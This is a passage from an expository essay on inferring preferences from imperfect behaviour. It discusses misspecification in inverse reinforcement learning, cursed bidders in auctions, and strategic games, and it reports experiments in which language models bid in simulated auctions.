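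Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated biases in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. For a test with real people, they collected attempts at the game from 10 players, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. As the assumed planner moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation of the players, the inferred position became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the experiment moved the assumed planner directly towards the correct model. Researchers who improve a model of bidding do not know the correct model, and may improve its treatment of noise while leaving out the false belief.

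In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and measure errors in a way that can make opposite rewards look close. Their own measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Using it, they prove that under any planner that changes behaviour smoothly with the reward, two people can behave almost identically but have rewards almost as far apart as possible.

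Under the logit rule with a precision of 3.59, a person who gains 0.001 more from one option than from another chooses it 50.1% of the time, and a person who gains 0.001 less chooses it 49.9% of the time. Opposite preferences can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour. The result is limited, however, because its measure ignores how much is at stake, and mistaking one of these people for the other would hardly hurt either of them.

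The theorem about transition functions bears more directly on auctions. Skalse and Abate show that if a program is even slightly wrong about how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they describe as very large. Suppose a certain bid wins one auction in six. Adding 500 to the reward for winning with that bid and subtracting 100 from the reward for losing with it leaves the average reward unchanged, so no behaviour could reveal the change. But if the bid really wins one percentage point more often, the same change adds 6 per auction, far more than the money usually at stake.

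A false belief about rivals is this type of error. Cohen and Li describe a cursed bidder as playing a "virtual" game in which the object's private value to him is r(x). He may play this game perfectly even though it isn't the game he is in. An analyst who assumes the bidder knows the true game therefore misspecifies the transition function, no matter how well the analyst models the bidder's noise. So does an analyst who assumes the wrong level of level-k thinking.

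The resulting error is much smaller than the theorem allows. In the constructed example, an error of 0.1 in χ changes the inferred taste by 0.8, and an error of 0.2 changes it by 1.6. The change stays proportional to the error in χ because the analyst considers only rewards that consist of money plus a fixed taste, which excludes additions like the 500 and the −100. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among them. A proportional error can still reverse a conclusion. Winners break even at a χ of about 0.36, so an analyst who puts χ at 0.3 when it is 0.4 will conclude that the auction leaves winners better off when it leaves them worse off.

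### When several people respond to one another

A person's behaviour in a game depends on what the other players do, so a reward that explains his behaviour against one opponent may not predict how he will respond to another. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds by the logit rule. For instance, a wildlife agency (the leader) chooses patrol routes without knowing what poachers (the followers) are after.

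They prove that in some games, an agency that observes poachers' responses to only one patrol plan cannot reliably find a good plan, even with unlimited observations, because two different rewards can produce the same response to that plan but different responses to others. They therefore let the leader choose plans that will be informative about the reward. After K rounds, the leader's shortfall from the best plan is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves it. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, develop a similar method that also weighs what the leader learns against the losses from experimenting.

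A seller who always runs the same six-bidder auction is like an agency that uses only one patrol plan. The seller can vary the number of bidders, but this may also change how cursed they are. Bergerault and colleagues rule out a similar problem by assuming that the follower obeys the logit rule whatever the leader does, so each new plan reveals more about the reward. Suppose bidders have a taste of 4 and are half-cursed in groups of six, but not cursed in groups of three because a smaller group is easier to think about. They bid their signals in both groups. A seller who assumes that χ is the same in both will wrongly conclude that they are fully cursed and have no taste for winning.

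Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that watching a person in many tasks does not necessarily reveal the reward if the planner is unknown. In the auction, even bids from a thousand group sizes may not be enough to infer the payoffs if χ can change freely between them.

Another approach, studied in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), is to pay players according to what they do and learn their preferences from how they react. The paper assumes only that each player does about as well over time as he could have done with the best single choice in hindsight, which is weaker than assuming equilibrium. Persistently cursed bidders violate even this assumption. In the constructed example, each could have gained 0.87 per auction by always bidding 9.6 below his signal, so an analyst who relied on the assumption would again infer a taste of 8.

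Whether we can learn about χ from the change in bids also depends on the choice of payment. If the experimenter pays every winner an extra 1, all bids rise by 1 whatever χ is. If the experimenter pays it to only one of the bidders, as Avery and Kagel did, the response does depend on χ.

### Reporting a set of rewards

Much recent work tries to find every reward consistent with the behaviour instead of picking one. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, calculate how much data this requires when two players are in or near equilibrium, and name auctions as one application. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does something similar for players in a quantal response equilibrium whose choices fit more than one reward.

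These sets reflect the uncertainty better than a single estimate does, but they still depend on how large a mistake the analyst allows. In the constructed example, suppose the analyst assumes only that bidding one's signal costs a bidder at most 0.10 per auction compared with his best bid. The taste must then be between about 5.8 and 8.3, so winners gain between 0.7 and 3.1. If the bidders are fully cursed, the true values lie outside these ranges. To include them, the analyst has to allow mistakes that cost as much as 0.87. The taste could then be anything from 0 to about 9.5, and winners could be doing anything from losing 5.1 to gaining 4.4.

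*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows such sets by combining the behaviour of several people who each make mistakes of limited size. A reward has to be consistent with all of them, so people who err in different ways can rule out more rewards together than any one of them alone. Combining the six bidders would not help here, because they all make the same mistake and so yield the same range.

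Most of these methods also assume that people's behaviour stays the same while the program collects data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors makes this assumption too, and studies people who are still learning. Many auction subjects are also still learning, so a program that pooled their early and late bids would estimate a taste for winning that fit neither the early bids nor the late ones.

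### Language models as bidders

Experiments with language models offer another check, because the experimenter can tell the bidder what goal to pursue. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five models bid in simulated three-bidder auctions and instructed them all to maximise expected profit. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The instruction doesn't guarantee that a model pursues profit, but it gives the model no reason to prefer winning for its own sake.

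In private-value auctions, the bids of one of the models, GPT-5-mini, differed from the equilibrium by an average of only 0.1% under the first-price rule and 0.2% under the second-price rule. In common-value auctions, the deviations were 30% and 15%. Shah and colleagues calculate the common-value benchmark differently, from profits, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the change is too large to ignore. An analyst who had tested the model with private values would have had excellent evidence that it bids optimally. If he had then assumed the same for common values, he would have mistaken its errors for preferences.

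The wording of the rules also affects what an analyst infers. Shah and colleagues described the same second-price private-value auction in two ways. The usual description states the rules, while the other also tells bidders to think of their bid as the point at which they would drop out as a price clock rises. In equilibrium, a bidder with a taste of c bids c more than his value under either description. The table shows the average taste that an analyst who assumed equilibrium would infer under each description, when values averaged about 24.5.

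| Model | Inferred taste, usual description | Inferred taste, clock description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.2 | −2.3 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to enjoy winning under one description and dislike it under the other, although the payoffs and the instruction to maximise profit are the same. The difference more plausibly comes from how the model works out its bid than from its preferences. People's bids also change with the description. In a human experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, the clock description made subjects considerably more likely to bid exactly their value. An analyst who assumed that those subjects understood the auction equally well under both descriptions would have to conclude that the wording changed how much they enjoyed winning.
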